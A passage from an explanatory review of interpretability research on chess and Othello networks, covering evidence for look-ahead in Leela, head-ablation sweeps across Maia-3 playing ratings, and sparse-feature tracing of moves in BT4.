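L12H12 can pass on the information that a rook on h4 would give checkmate, but another part of the network has to compute it. Jenner and colleagues suspected a group of heads whose attention follows the moves of a particular piece. In a knight head, for example, each square attends mainly to the squares a knight's move away. By inspecting attention patterns on random examples, they identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly over the layers. They found at most a handful of queen heads and suspect that Leela handles queens by combining rook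 and bishop heads.

The researchers tested whether these heads help to work out the consequences of the third move. Suppose that move is a rook going from d4 to h4. They cut all the information that the rook heads send out from h4, except what goes to d4. The exception leaves Leela able to represent the move itself, while the cut makes it harder to compute what a rook on h4 would attack. They used only puzzles whose solutions continue beyond the third move, so that there were further consequences to work out.

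In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the best first move fell by at least 1.5. This effect is broader than that of the single weight in L12H12, as might be expected from an intervention on more than 20 heads. Cutting heads for other piece types had little effect, and so did cutting the flow out of a random square.

The controls make it unlikely that the cut simply causes general damage to the network, but they don't show that the heads exist for look-ahead. A rook head is also useful for working out what a rook attacks now, and Jenner and colleagues expect that these heads do many simple jobs like this. They also expect that heads not specific to one type of piece take part in look-ahead.

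### Reading the third move with a probe

Patching and ablation show that the third move's target square matters, but not what it holds. To find out whether Leela's activations identify the third move, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe modelled on L12H12. The probe starts from the vector $h_{t_1}$ at the first move's target and gives every square $y$ a score:

$$\text{score}(y) = (U h_y) \cdot (V h_{t_1})$$

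$U$ and $V$ are learned matrices that compress each 768-number vector to 32 numbers. An attention head matches the contents of two squares in the same way. The probe predicts that the third move will land on the square with the highest score, and a second probe of the same form then predicts which square the piece moves from.

The probe picked the correct target square in 92% of held-out puzzles when it read the activations after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. That is well above the 1.6% expected by chance, probably because even random layers pass on some information about where the pieces are. The 15% is therefore a better baseline than 1.6% for measuring what training added. Accuracy could reach 92% only because the filter kept puzzles with an obvious reply and a single good continuation.

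In the interview with Filan, Jenner said that the probe alone would be suggestive but hard to interpret. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often harms Leela's play, but random changes of a similar size can do just as much harm. The team also had no experiment in which adding a direction made Leela choose a different, specific move. Nanda and colleagues achieved that kind of control with board squares in Othello-GPT, and achieving it in Leela would be much stronger evidence that Leela uses the information the probe reads.

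### Different heads for different kinds of line

Cruz used the same network and puzzles, and sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square. The first target gets the number 1, and each new target gets the next unused number. The knight puzzle is labeled 112, because the knight and the pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands on a different square.

| Pattern | What happens | Heads that matter most |
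|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the solver plays elsewhere | L12H12 |
| 111 | All three moves land on one square, in a series of captures | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 122 | The opponent moves elsewhere, and the solver captures that piece | none stands out |
| 123 | Three different target squares | none stands out |

L12H12 matters mainly when the solver gives up a piece and then plays on another square. Patching the whole head lowered the log odds by 0.73 on 112 such puzzles, the largest effect of any head on any of the four patterns. In these puzzles, the head's link from the third move to the first mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. Another head, L12H17, had little effect in three-move puzzles but was important in some five-move ones, and its link mattered more when there was no checkmate.

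Cruz used puzzles with longer solutions to check whether these mechanisms depend on a move's position in the solution. In a 11223 puzzle, the solver loses a piece on one square, loses another on a second, then plays the fifth move on a third. The last three moves have the same form as a 112 puzzle. Patching the fifth move's target square had a strong effect in these puzzles, and L12H12 carried information from that square directly to the first move's target. In 11233 puzzles, where the fifth move captures the piece that the opponent has just moved, patching the fifth move's target had little effect.

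Cruz concludes that the head responds to the relation between consecutive moves, whether they are moves 1 to 3 or moves 3 to 5. If so, Leela reuses one mechanism at different depths, as one would expect from a general procedure rather than a separate rule for each situation. But in 12334 puzzles, the head linked the third move to the first, although Cruz's rule predicted that it would mainly carry information from the fifth, and in 12344 puzzles the expected link was missing.

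The evidence for the seventh move is much weaker. Cruz collected about 2,200 puzzles with seven-move solutions, relaxing the filter to find enough. Patching the seventh move's target square usually had a small effect, and a probe for that square did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Cruz describes the network as processing information up to seven moves ahead, but it is safer to say that the fifth move matters in some kinds of line and that there are faint traces of the seventh.

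### Two lines at once

Everything so far concerns a single line of play. The paper by Jenner and colleagues does not test for search across several lines, but Jenner described an informal test to Filan. The team set up a few positions in which either of two first moves starts a checkmate, then intervened on the moves while watching Leela's evaluation. The evaluation stayed high when they disrupted one move, but disrupting both lowered it by more than the sum of the separate effects, as if Leela were computing that one *or* the other would win. They never published this because they had no rigorous way of finding many such positions.

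Cruz made a more systematic attempt, using only puzzles that offered two first moves that Leela rated at 30% or more each, with a confident continuation after both. The two lines had to use different target squares, neither could end in checkmate, and the contrast position had to work for both. About 600 of roughly four million puzzles met these conditions.

When Cruz patched the target square of the third move in one line, Leela's output often shifted towards the first move of the other line. The attention head L12H12 appeared to link each line's third move to that line's first move, with little crossover between the lines. Leela therefore seems to represent the later moves of both lines in the same forward pass, at least in some of these positions.

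This does not show that Leela compares the lines. A network's move probabilities must add up to one, so anything that lowers one candidate's probability raises the others'. Two independent mechanisms, each supporting its own move, would produce the same shift even if the moves were compared only when the probabilities were calculated. The samples were also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each of the four patterns Cruz analysed. Lin and colleagues, who trace features through a whole Leela network, also report that it processes several considerations in parallel.

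### Is it look-ahead?

Each experiment shows that some part of Leela matters in a particular set of positions. The claim that Leela looks ahead is an inference from these results, and there are several reasons to question it.

#### Leela had already solved the puzzles

The filter kept only puzzles that Leela gets right, so the findings might describe only its successes. Jenner and colleagues reply that they needed to know which line to look for, that they don't claim look-ahead in every position, and that human players also judge many positions without calculating.

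Sandmann and colleagues have since repeated the main tests on 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers find the right move but the full network plays another. The results were similar, though the causal effects were somewhat smaller. Removing the key weight in L12H12 again reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and the probe reached 79%, compared with 90% on their set of solved puzzles. So the effects don't depend on Leela playing the right move. But these are still hard tactical puzzles, and a puzzle qualified only if Leela was confident about the solver's later moves. Nobody has shown how often the same mechanisms matter in an ordinary middlegame.

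#### Most of the puzzles are sacrifices

In 83% of the filtered puzzles, the first and second moves share a target square, compared with 47% before filtering. The solver often gives up a piece, which is the sort of move a weak network misses. The averages above therefore come mostly from puzzles with sacrifices.

Jenner and colleagues reran every experiment on the two groups separately. When the first and second moves had different targets, most effects were weaker but had the same general form. L12H12 was the exception. In this group, removing its link from the third target to the first had a smaller effect than removing the other 4,095 weights. The team suggests that some of the parts they found may specialise in sacrifices, and Cruz's results on sorted puzzles support this. The importance of the third move's target is therefore a more general finding than the role of L12H12, which is largely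 specific to one family of tactics.

The researchers also considered whether effects they attributed to the first move's target really belonged to the second's, since the two moves can share a target square. When the two squares differed, the second move's target was not comparably important. Cutting L12H12's link from the third move's target to the second's had even less effect than cutting its link from the third's to the first's.

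#### The opponent's reply has little direct effect

A player who calculates "knight to g6, pawn takes, rook to h4" has to consider the pawn's capture. Yet patching the second move's target square has little effect when that square differs from the other moves' targets, and Cruz found the same for the second and fourth moves in longer lines. The opponent's replies therefore seem to be missing from the supposed calculation.

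Jenner and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The opponent's reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, so Leela may have little to work out. Also, hiding the opponent's best reply should tend to make the first move look better, not worse, because the move's refutation is missing. Cruz adds that probes can predict the opponent's target squares with high accuracy, so the information is present even though patching doesn't clearly show that Leela uses it.

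The choice of contrast position may also be part of the explanation. With a pawn on h6, Black can still capture the knight on g6. If Leela represents that capture the same way on both boards, patching cannot detect its role. A better test would use contrast positions that change the opponent's reply but leave the third move available.

#### Recognising a pattern several moves long

One reader of Jenner's post proposed an explanation that needs no look-ahead. Leela may have learned that knight to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h column. It would then recognise the whole combination as one pattern, without stepping through the resulting positions.

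The experiments don't rule out that the network recognizes a pattern rather than calculating. Part of such a pattern is that a rook can reach h4 with a clear line to the king. A network with one token per square could reasonably store that fact on h4 and use L12H12 to send it to g6. Patching h4, cutting the link and reading h4 with a probe could then give much the same results as in a network that calculates.

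Jenner's claim is also weaker than the word "look-ahead" may suggest. Jenner told Filan that the term means Leela represents specific moves it is likely to make later and uses them to choose the current one. The algorithm is unknown. Leela might start from an attractive checkmate and look for a way to set it up, or it might take each candidate move and work out what could follow. A rich enough pattern recogniser that marks h4 as the rook's destination arguably meets the same definition.

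Some evidence supports a more general procedure. The third move's target matters across thousands of different puzzles, the heads that matter match the type of piece that will move, and in some five-move lines L12H12 plays the same role for the fifth move as for the third. The evidence against it includes the specialised heads, the difference between checkmates and other wins, and the puzzles with no effect. Cruz states that the results cannot separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

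Positions where the two explanations predict different moves would be more informative than further patching on ordinary puzzles, as with the knight fork, especially if the line fails in a way that is unlikely to have come up in Leela's training. The reader who raised the objection had started collecting positions with unintuitive solutions for a similar purpose, but had put the work on hold.

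## Ranking attention heads by removing them at different playing strengths

Researchers can rank attention heads by removing each one in turn and measuring how much the score of a chosen move changes. This is simpler than activation patching, which needs a carefully chosen second board for every position, so it is easy to repeat on thousands of positions. Maia-3 takes a player rating as input, so researchers can also repeat the ranking at different playing strengths without changing the network's weights.

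### One head at a time

In an ablation sweep, the researcher first runs the network normally to get the logit of the move being studied. The researcher then removes one head's output, runs the network again on the same board and records how much the logit changes. Repeating this for each head produces a map with one cell per head. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces the procedure to a 2019 study of BERT, a language model with 144 heads, most of which contributed little. Litman used the 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3, which has 8 layers of 16 heads, so each position takes 128 extra runs and produces an 8-by-16 map.

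Code meant to remove one attention head can easily remove part of every head instead. Each layer places its heads' outputs side by side and multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. The mistake is to zero a slice of the numbers after that multiplication, when each slice contains contributions from every head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and compared it with the correct method on GPT-2 small, an early language model. The two methods' head scores had a correlation of only 0.057, and their five top-ranked heads did not overlap.

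Even a correct sweep can underrate a head if other heads compensate for its loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes three heads in GPT-2 small that help complete a sentence with the right name. Removing all three changes the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28 logits out of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. A sweep also underrates the backups, because they do little while the main heads are working. But *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes that backups usually restore only part of the lost performance (about 70% in one study), so a sweep can usually still detect the main heads.

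### What to put in a head's place

The simplest replacement for a head's output is zero, which Litman used. The alternatives are its average output over many positions and its output on one other position.

A head's output can be split into its average and a variation specific to the current board. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, replacing the output with zero removes both parts, while replacing it with the average removes only the variation. The later layers were trained with the average present, so removing it can disrupt them even if the head contributed no useful information about the current board.

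Li and Janson (*Optimal ablation for interpretability*, 2024) measured how much the choice of replacement matters on a name-completion task like the one above. For each component, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage. For the median component, this constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing with zero, so most of the apparent importance under zero ablation came from the unsuitable replacement. The ranking from zero ablation had a rank correlation of 0.590 with one based on carefully matched sentences, and the ranking from replacing with the average had a correlation of 0.825.

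Replacing a head's output with its average can hide the head's importance if the average comes from the wrong positions. Suppose a head detects forks, and a researcher averages its output over boards that all contain one. The average then includes the fork signal, so the head may look unimportant. Averaging over ordinary positions avoids this.

An output from another position is realistic, but it can carry false information, such as a threat from a knight that isn't on the current board. Using a nearly identical board, as in the Leela experiments, limits this problem but doesn't show the role of features the two boards share.

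Replacing a head's output with zeros or with its average sometimes makes little difference to the result. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five heads from a Llama model cut its performance on maths word problems by 41% with zeros and 36% with averages. Rerunning part of the sweep with averages would show whether the choice matters for Maia-3. Each rating would need its own average, because a head's typical output may change with the rating.

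### A move's score and its probability

Rankings also depend on whether the researcher measures a move's logit or its probability. In this invented example, the network chooses between a fork and one alternative:

| | Fork's logit | Alternative's logit | Fork's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 3 | 2 | 73% |
| Head A removed | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| Head B removed | 3 | 4 | 27% |

Ranking the heads by their effect on the fork's logit gives the opposite order to ranking them by their effect on its probability. Head A raises the logits of both moves equally, so removing it changes the fork's logit but not its probability. Head B lowers only the alternative's logit, so removing it changes the fork's probability but not its logit. As with Leela, probability can also hide large effects on moves that the network is already almost certain to play.

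Litman measured the logit of a single move so that the result would not depend on the other moves. As a result, the sweep counts heads like A and misses heads like B. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends the difference between two logits, which in chess could be the fork's logit minus the best alternative's. The log odds used for Leela have a similar advantage and take every other move into account.

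### Changing the rating but not the weights

Maia-3 represents a rating $k$ as a mixture of two learned vectors, one for very weak play and one for engine-level play:

$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{5000-k}{5000}$$

The mixture is 86% weak at a rating of 700 and half weak, half strong at 2500. The network attaches one such vector per player to the input for each square. Monroe and colleagues balanced the training games across ratings from below 600 to above 2600, so Litman's range of 700 to 2500 falls within the ratings the network was trained on.

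L5H2 is the same head at every rating because the weights don't change, whereas heads with the same number in two separately trained networks may have unrelated functions.

Litman collected 500 forks each by pawns, bishops, knights and rooks from human games on Lichess. Every fork attacks the king and queen at once, captures nothing and lands on a well-defended square. The sweep covers 19 ratings, spaced 100 points apart, and takes about 1.2 million ablated runs per piece.

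To summarise each map in one number, Litman used the causal centre of mass, which is the average layer weighted by how much the heads in each layer matter. If $m_\ell$ is the sum of the absolute logit changes from removing each head in layer $\ell$, then

$$\text{COM} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=0}^{7} \ell \, m_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=0}^{7} m_\ell}$$

Suppose that at a low rating, layers 2, 5 and 7 have masses of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the other layers have none. The centre of mass is

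$$\frac{2(0.6) + 5(0.2) + 7(0.2)}{0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2} = 3.6$$

If the masses at a high rating are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6, the centre of mass is 4.7. It has moved 1.1 layers deeper, even though layer 2 contributes the same amount as before.

In Litman's data, the centre of mass for forks moved deeper at each of the 18 rating steps, for all four pieces. The table shows the total shift, in layers, between ratings 700 and 2500, and includes two comparison moves from the same set of positions.

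| Forking piece | Fork positions | Fork | Best other move | Blunder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 261 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Bishop | 243 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Knight | 368 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Rook | 238 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

The fork column includes only positions where the fork was Maia-3's top choice at every rating. The network would therefore always play the measured move, but the sample favours forks that even weak players find. Much of the shift happened at low ratings; for knights, 0.50 of the 0.88-layer shift came between 700 and 1100.

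Litman also used the logit lens to measure the depth at which a fork first reached 75% of its final logit. This depth, too, increased almost steadily with the rating. Litman notes that one might have expected the opposite, since a stronger player could benefit from detecting forks early and using the remaining layers to build on them.

The centre of mass is a poor guide to where the important heads are. For rook forks it moved from 3.13 to 3.63, but equal mass in all eight layers would give 3.5. A value near the middle can therefore come from heads at both ends of the network. Taking absolute values also hides whether a head supports or opposes the move.

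### How much of the shift is about forks

The shift probably doesn't just reflect Maia-3's greater confidence in strong moves at higher ratings, because moves that lost probability also shifted deeper. In each position, Litman took the most probable blunder according to the network, meaning a move that leaves a piece free to capture. Between ratings of 700 and 2500, the probability of these blunders fell by a third in the bishop positions and by more than half in the others, yet their centre of mass moved 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper. The best other move also lost probability and moved deeper.

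To isolate the part of the shift specific to forks, Litman subtracted the shift of the best other move in the same position. Over all 500 knight forks, the raw shift was 0.850 layers and the best other move's shift was 0.337, leaving an excess of 0.513. About 40% of the knight fork's shift is therefore not specific to forks.

Litman made the same comparison for 13 types of chess puzzle and found a smaller excess in every one. The largest was 0.30, for checkmates in which a knight attacks a king trapped by its own pieces. Checkmates in one, two and three turns had similar excesses (0.15, 0.10 and 0.12), and sacrifices had almost none. Litman compares the overall trend with research showing that human experts plan further ahead than beginners. The checkmate results are little evidence that Maia-3 does the same, because if deeper layers meant longer calculation, the longer checkmates should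 have shifted more.

### Editing the board to take a fork apart

Either the check or the attack on the queen could have caused the fork's shift, so Litman edited the boards to separate them. In one version, the same move still gives check but no longer attacks the queen. In another, Litman moved the enemy king, as described earlier, so the move attacks the queen without giving check. In a third, the move attacks two pieces other than the king and queen. Each edited board had to be legal, and the moving piece had to remain safe from capture.

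| Piece | Full fork | Check only | Attack on queen only | Attack on two other pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Knight | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Rook | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

For these three pieces, neither a check nor an attack on the queen accounts for the fork's shift by itself. But a pawn move that only gives check produces about as large a shift as a full pawn fork.

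The knight fork's shift is larger than the check and queen-attack shifts added together (0.86 against 0.74). Litman considers this consistent with a fork being more than the sum of its parts. The evidence is weak, because the rook's result is the opposite and because a centre of mass is a ratio, so its shifts need not add up even if the heads' contributions do.

An earlier study by Litman, *Fork Around and Find Out Part 2* (July 2026), tested the idea more directly on the 5-million-parameter Maia-3. It used the logit lens to compare the forking move's logit on four versions of the board:

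$$I = \text{fork} - \text{check only} - \text{queen attack only} + \text{neither}$$

If the network simply adds the value of the check to the value of the queen attack, $I$ is zero. It stayed near zero through most of the network and rose to about 1.5 logits at the end. That model, at least, seems to build most of a fork's score by adding the two values.

### What the individual heads do

The map for the larger model shows that the shift comes from deeper heads adding to a shallow head's contribution rather than replacing it. Removing the shallow head, L2H8, changes a fork's logit by 0.5 to 0.75 at every rating, whichever piece is forking. As the rating rises, the deeper heads L5H2 and L7H12 become four to eight times as important for knight forks, and together they account for 30% of the total mass at 2500.

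Studying a network at a single setting can be misleading. A sweep at a rating of 700 would make L2H8 look important to the fork circuit, while a sweep at 2500 would attribute much more importance to L5H2 and L7H12. Backup heads complicate the comparison, because a head that looks unimportant at 700 may do useful work that other heads can take over when it is removed. Removing L2H8 first and then repeating the sweep at both ratings would help check for this.

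Litman suggests that L2H8 does a simple job, such as locating pieces worth forking, and that the deeper heads work out the geometry. He bases this mostly on attention patterns. L2H8 tends to attend to valuable pieces that are close together on a diagonal, while L5H2 follows the knight's move and L7H12 does something similar but less precisely.

The smaller model is an example of how such a reading can be wrong. One of its heads, L5H5, seemed to detect forks. (Its head numbers don't correspond to those above.) Removing L5H5 cut the logit of knight forks by an average of 2.94, while removing any other head in the layer changed it by no more than 0.14. Without L5H5, the fork was no longer the top move in 62 of 100 positions.

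Litman then tried forks by pawns, as *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* (August 2026) describes. Across 250 of these, removing L5H5 changed the fork's logit by only 0.10. The head was responding to knight moves, rather like the heads in Leela that follow a particular piece. To see what it did with them, Litman removed it for knight moves that were not forks:

| Knight move | Change in logit without L5H5 |
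|---|---|
| Top choice, makes a real threat | −0.67 |
| Top choice, quiet | −0.30 |
| Unlikely choice, makes a real threat | +0.27 |
| Unlikely choice, quiet | +0.78 |

Litman concluded that L5H5 is a "knight move auditor" that supports knight moves that create real threats and suppresses pointless ones. But "top choice" and "unlikely choice" depend on Maia-3's own probabilities. Any head that strongly influences knight moves will tend to have raised the probability of the top-ranked ones and lowered the probability of those near the bottom, whether or not it distinguishes good moves from bad. Labels based on value loss would avoid this circularity.

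A further test is more convincing because it sorts moves by what is on the board. Among knight moves that attack a piece without creating a real threat, removing L5H5 raises the logit by 0.56 when the target is a queen and lowers it by 0.11 when the target is a pawn. So the head seems to distinguish between kinds of knight move, and "fork detector" was too narrow a description.

L5H2 and L7H12 in the larger model need the same tests before anyone calls them fork heads. Litman measured the effect of removing them on forks. If removing them also has a large effect on knight moves that fork nothing, then the effect that increases with the rating applies to knight moves in general.

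## Tracing a move's computation through sparse features

The Maia-3 head in *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* looked like a fork detector until Litman tested it on other knight moves. This mistake is easy to make when one head or neuron has several functions, because an experiment on one type of position may reveal only one of them. Researchers can try to avoid it by training a second model that splits heads and neurons into smaller units, ideally with one function each. Lin and colleagues did this for every layer of BT4, a recent Leela network, and used the units to trace individual moves through the whole network.

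### Why neurons and heads mix functions

A network can represent more features than it has neurons if only a few are active at once. Suppose a layer has two neurons per square and has to record three facts: whether a knight attacks the square, whether a rook does, and whether the enemy king is next to it. It could assign the facts three directions 120 degrees apart, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the knight fact is true, the stored vector is (1, 0). Its dot product with the knight direction is 1, and with the other two it is −0.5, so a later layer that sets negative values to zero recovers the right fact. But the first neuron's value changes when any of the three facts is true, so a researcher who looked at that neuron alone would find that it responds to knights, rooks and kings.

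This arrangement is called superposition. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that attention heads have the same problem. They cite language-model heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" but also handle acronyms and copying. They also cite an attempt to interpret every head in GPT-2, which failed for more than 90% of them. Several heads can also share a single function, which He, Wang and colleagues found for about a quarter of the units they extracted. Removing one head may therefore weaken several functions without eliminating any.

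### Splitting an MLP layer

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that encodes a vector of activations as a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from that list. Each entry in the list is a sparse feature. Because only a few entries can be non-zero at a time, training tends to make each one represent a single recurring pattern. This helps a researcher see what a vector contains, but not how the MLP computed it.

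A transcoder has the same form but a different target: it reads the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write it as

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the MLP's input at one token position, $z$ is the list of feature activations, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) that determines when it becomes active, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) that it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Training minimises

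$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises having too much active at once, with $\lambda$ setting the balance.

Transcoders make it easier to follow a computation from layer to layer. If an early feature $i$ has activation $z_i$ and decoder vector $d_i$, and a later feature $j$ has encoder vector $e_j$, then $i$ directly contributes $z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$ to $j$ at the same token position. The product $d_i \cdot e_j$ depends only on trained weights, so it is the same for every input, and $z_i$ determines how much the connection matters on the current input. This formula is not exact in Leela because Leela rescales its residual stream after every addition.

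*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a transcoder can also match the MLP's output while computing it differently. One proposed remedy, called Jacobian matching, is to train the transcoder to respond to small changes in the input as the MLP does.

When a chess network has one token per square, researchers can also see where on the board each feature is active. Monroe and colleagues trained a variant on Maia-3 in which a feature can write to several later layers. Many of its 8,192 features respond to tactics such as forks and pins and are most active on the squares involved. The team could make sense of others only after looking at the individual squares. They call their interpretability results preliminary.

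### Splitting an attention layer

Transcoders leave attention untouched. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the usual method for language models, in which researchers freeze the attention patterns that the original network computed for the input. The result can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. This is a serious limitation in chess, where attention has to carry information about threats from one square to another.

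Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, is the method that He, Wang and colleagues developed to fill this gap. It replaces the heads in a layer with thousands of simpler ones, only a few of which are active at any token position. An ordinary head moves a vector of many numbers, such as 64 in one of the language models they studied. A Lorsa head moves a single number:

$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(w_V \cdot x_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = z_i\, w_O$$

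The attention weight $A_{ij}$ is how strongly square $i$ attends to square $j$, and $w_V \cdot x_j$ is the one number the head reads from square $j$. The head's activation on square $i$, $z_i$, is the sum of these numbers weighted by attention, and the head writes it along one fixed direction, $w_O$. Since a Lorsa head has one activation and one output direction, Lin and colleagues treat it as a feature, like those of a transcoder.

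Suppose such a feature reads a value of 5 from a bishop on d3. If the attention weight from h7 to d3 is 0.6 and all other squares together contribute 0.2, the activation on h7 is 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 = 3.2. The breakdown by square shows that the bishop contributed 3 of the 3.2.

Some of these units are very narrow. When the language model Llama-3.1-8B adds 36 and 62, three Lorsa heads pass on the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. But in He and colleagues' design, groups of Lorsa heads share the weights that determine where they attend, so researchers can't treat the heads as fully independent.

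### Tracing the rules of Othello

Researchers tried sparse features on Othello before chess. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the output of every attention and MLP layer in a small Othello-GPT. They calculated each feature's contributions from the weights instead of patching features one by one. This works directly for the information that attention moves, which is a weighted sum. MLP neurons are not linear, so they fixed each neuron's degree of activation at its actual value and treated the rest as a sum.

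In one game, this method showed how the network detects that a disc has changed colour. The MLP feature for this change drew mainly on three attention features, one for each of three consecutive moves whose discs lay in a line. The attention heads added information about whose disc each one was, and the MLP combined these facts like a logical "and" to detect that a disc of one colour between two of the other had flipped.

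To check the shortcut for MLPs, the researchers compared it with patching on 180 features. For each feature, they listed the five largest contributors according to each method, then divided the number of contributors on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.68, about the value for two lists that share four of their five entries. The shortcut misses contributions that work by switching a neuron off. The researchers claim only to explain particular inputs.

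In the UCLA master's thesis *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) tested how many features have a simple description. The network plays on a 6-by-6 board and learned from random legal games. Inserting a transcoder or sparse autoencoder into any one layer lowered its legal-move accuracy from 99.62% by at most 0.33 percentage points, so the features preserve nearly everything the network needs to make legal moves.

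For each feature, Zhang trained a decision tree that used about 700 yes-or-no facts about the game to predict when the feature would be active. Zhang scored the predictions by F1, which combines precision (how often the feature is active when the tree predicts it) and recall (how many of its activations the tree predicts). In the first layer, 58.1% of transcoder features scored above 0.99, often with a rule as simple as "nobody has played on square 19 yet". In the sixth and last layer, 1.8% did. Many late features still scored above 0.90, but only with trees too complicated for a person to understand. Zhang concluded that tracing a full circuit was not possible, because it requires understandable features in every layer.

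Zhang also intervened on features in a single game. In the strongest example, swapping the first-layer features for "the last move was 32" and "the last move was 18" lowered the probability of squares that were legal only after the real move from 12.7% to 0.2%, and raised the probability of the one square legal only after the substitute from 0.05% to 14.1%. Like the standard Othello-GPT, both networks learned only which moves are legal, so these are circuits for the rules and not for strategy.

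### Building a pathway through Leela

BT4 has 15 layers, each with 32 attention heads and vectors of 1,024 numbers. Lin and colleagues trained a transcoder for every MLP layer and a Lorsa for every attention layer, each with 16,384 features. They kept the 30 largest activations on each square instead of using the penalty $\lambda$. One position therefore has 57,600 activations (30 features × 64 squares × 30 attention and MLP layers).

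The team reduces these to a graph called a reasoning pathway, which it builds separately for each candidate move. The basic operation is steering, which adds a multiple of a feature's output to the residual stream:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\, a\, W$$

Here $h$ is the original vector on a square, $a$ is the feature's activation there and $W$ is its decoder vector. A factor of $\alpha = -1$ cancels the feature's contribution. A factor of −2 goes further and replaces the contribution with its opposite. The pathway takes three steps:

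1. Cancel each active feature in turn and record how much the probability of the move changes. Keep the features with the largest effects (200 in the main case).
2. Cancel each of these features again and record the proportional change in every later feature that was kept.
3. Delete links that change the later feature by less than 10%, and group features with similar meanings to make the graph readable.

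Cancelling a feature is a reasonable way to rank it. Varying $\alpha$ from −2 to 2 for random features in 100 positions changed the probability of the top move almost linearly, with an average absolute correlation of 0.96. But because the ranking uses probability, a feature can enter a move's pathway by affecting only a rival move.

The replacement layers are also imperfect copies. Lin and colleagues report that each one explains more than 60% of the variance in the output of the layer it imitates, and that the fit is worst for attention in the middle layers. Up to 40% of the variance in such a layer's output may therefore be missing from the graph. The steering experiments still run on the original network, so these errors don't build up from layer to layer, as they would if researchers replaced all the layers at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that replacing all the MLPs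 in one language model with transcoders left the top prediction unchanged on only about half of the test prompts.

### Checking labels against the rules of chess

A pathway is only as informative as the labels on its features. Lin and colleagues labeled features by looking at the squares where the features were most active, then turned some of the labels into rules that a program can check. A rule's precision is the share of the feature's active squares that satisfy the rule, and its recall is the share of all rule-satisfying squares where the feature is active.

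| Rule for the square | Layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds one of the player's own pawns | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| The player's own bishop could reach it | 8 | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| An opposing rook covers it along the row | 0 | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| The player's own queen or rook could give check from it | 13 | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Has the same colour as the square of the player's own king | 7 | 100% | 8.6% |
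| The network's preferred move starts there | 14 | 88.0% | 1.7% |

High precision with low recall usually means a label is true but too broad. The feature in the last row is inactive on 98% of the squares where its label applies, so it must depend on some further condition that nobody has identified. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network divides such concepts more finely than their rules do. The label then helps explain why the feature is active on a given square, but we can't use it to predict where else the feature will be active.

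Precision can also make a label look more accurate than it is. Half the squares on the board have the same colour as the king's square, so a feature active at random would score 50% on the same-colour rule. The team describes the check feature as marking squares for *checkmate*, but its rule tests only for check, so the label is more specific than the test. The published table covers 21 features out of nearly half a million, and the team did not choose them at random.

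### A checkmate that Leela ranks second

The main case is a position in which White can checkmate at once by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen on h3 (Qxh7+). The black king cannot take the queen because White's bishop on d3 protects h7. Black's rook on f7 cannot take it because Black's knight on g7 is in the way.

BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%. It gives 35.8% to fxg7+, in which a pawn takes the knight with check, and 26.1% to Qxd7. This failure is unusual, since BT4 finds the right move in 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles. Lin and colleagues built pathways for all three moves and tested several of the features in them. The log odds in the table are calculated from their probabilities.

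| Intervention | Probability of Qxh7+ | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | – |
| Cut the bishop's information on its way from d3 to h7 | 23.4% | −0.3 |
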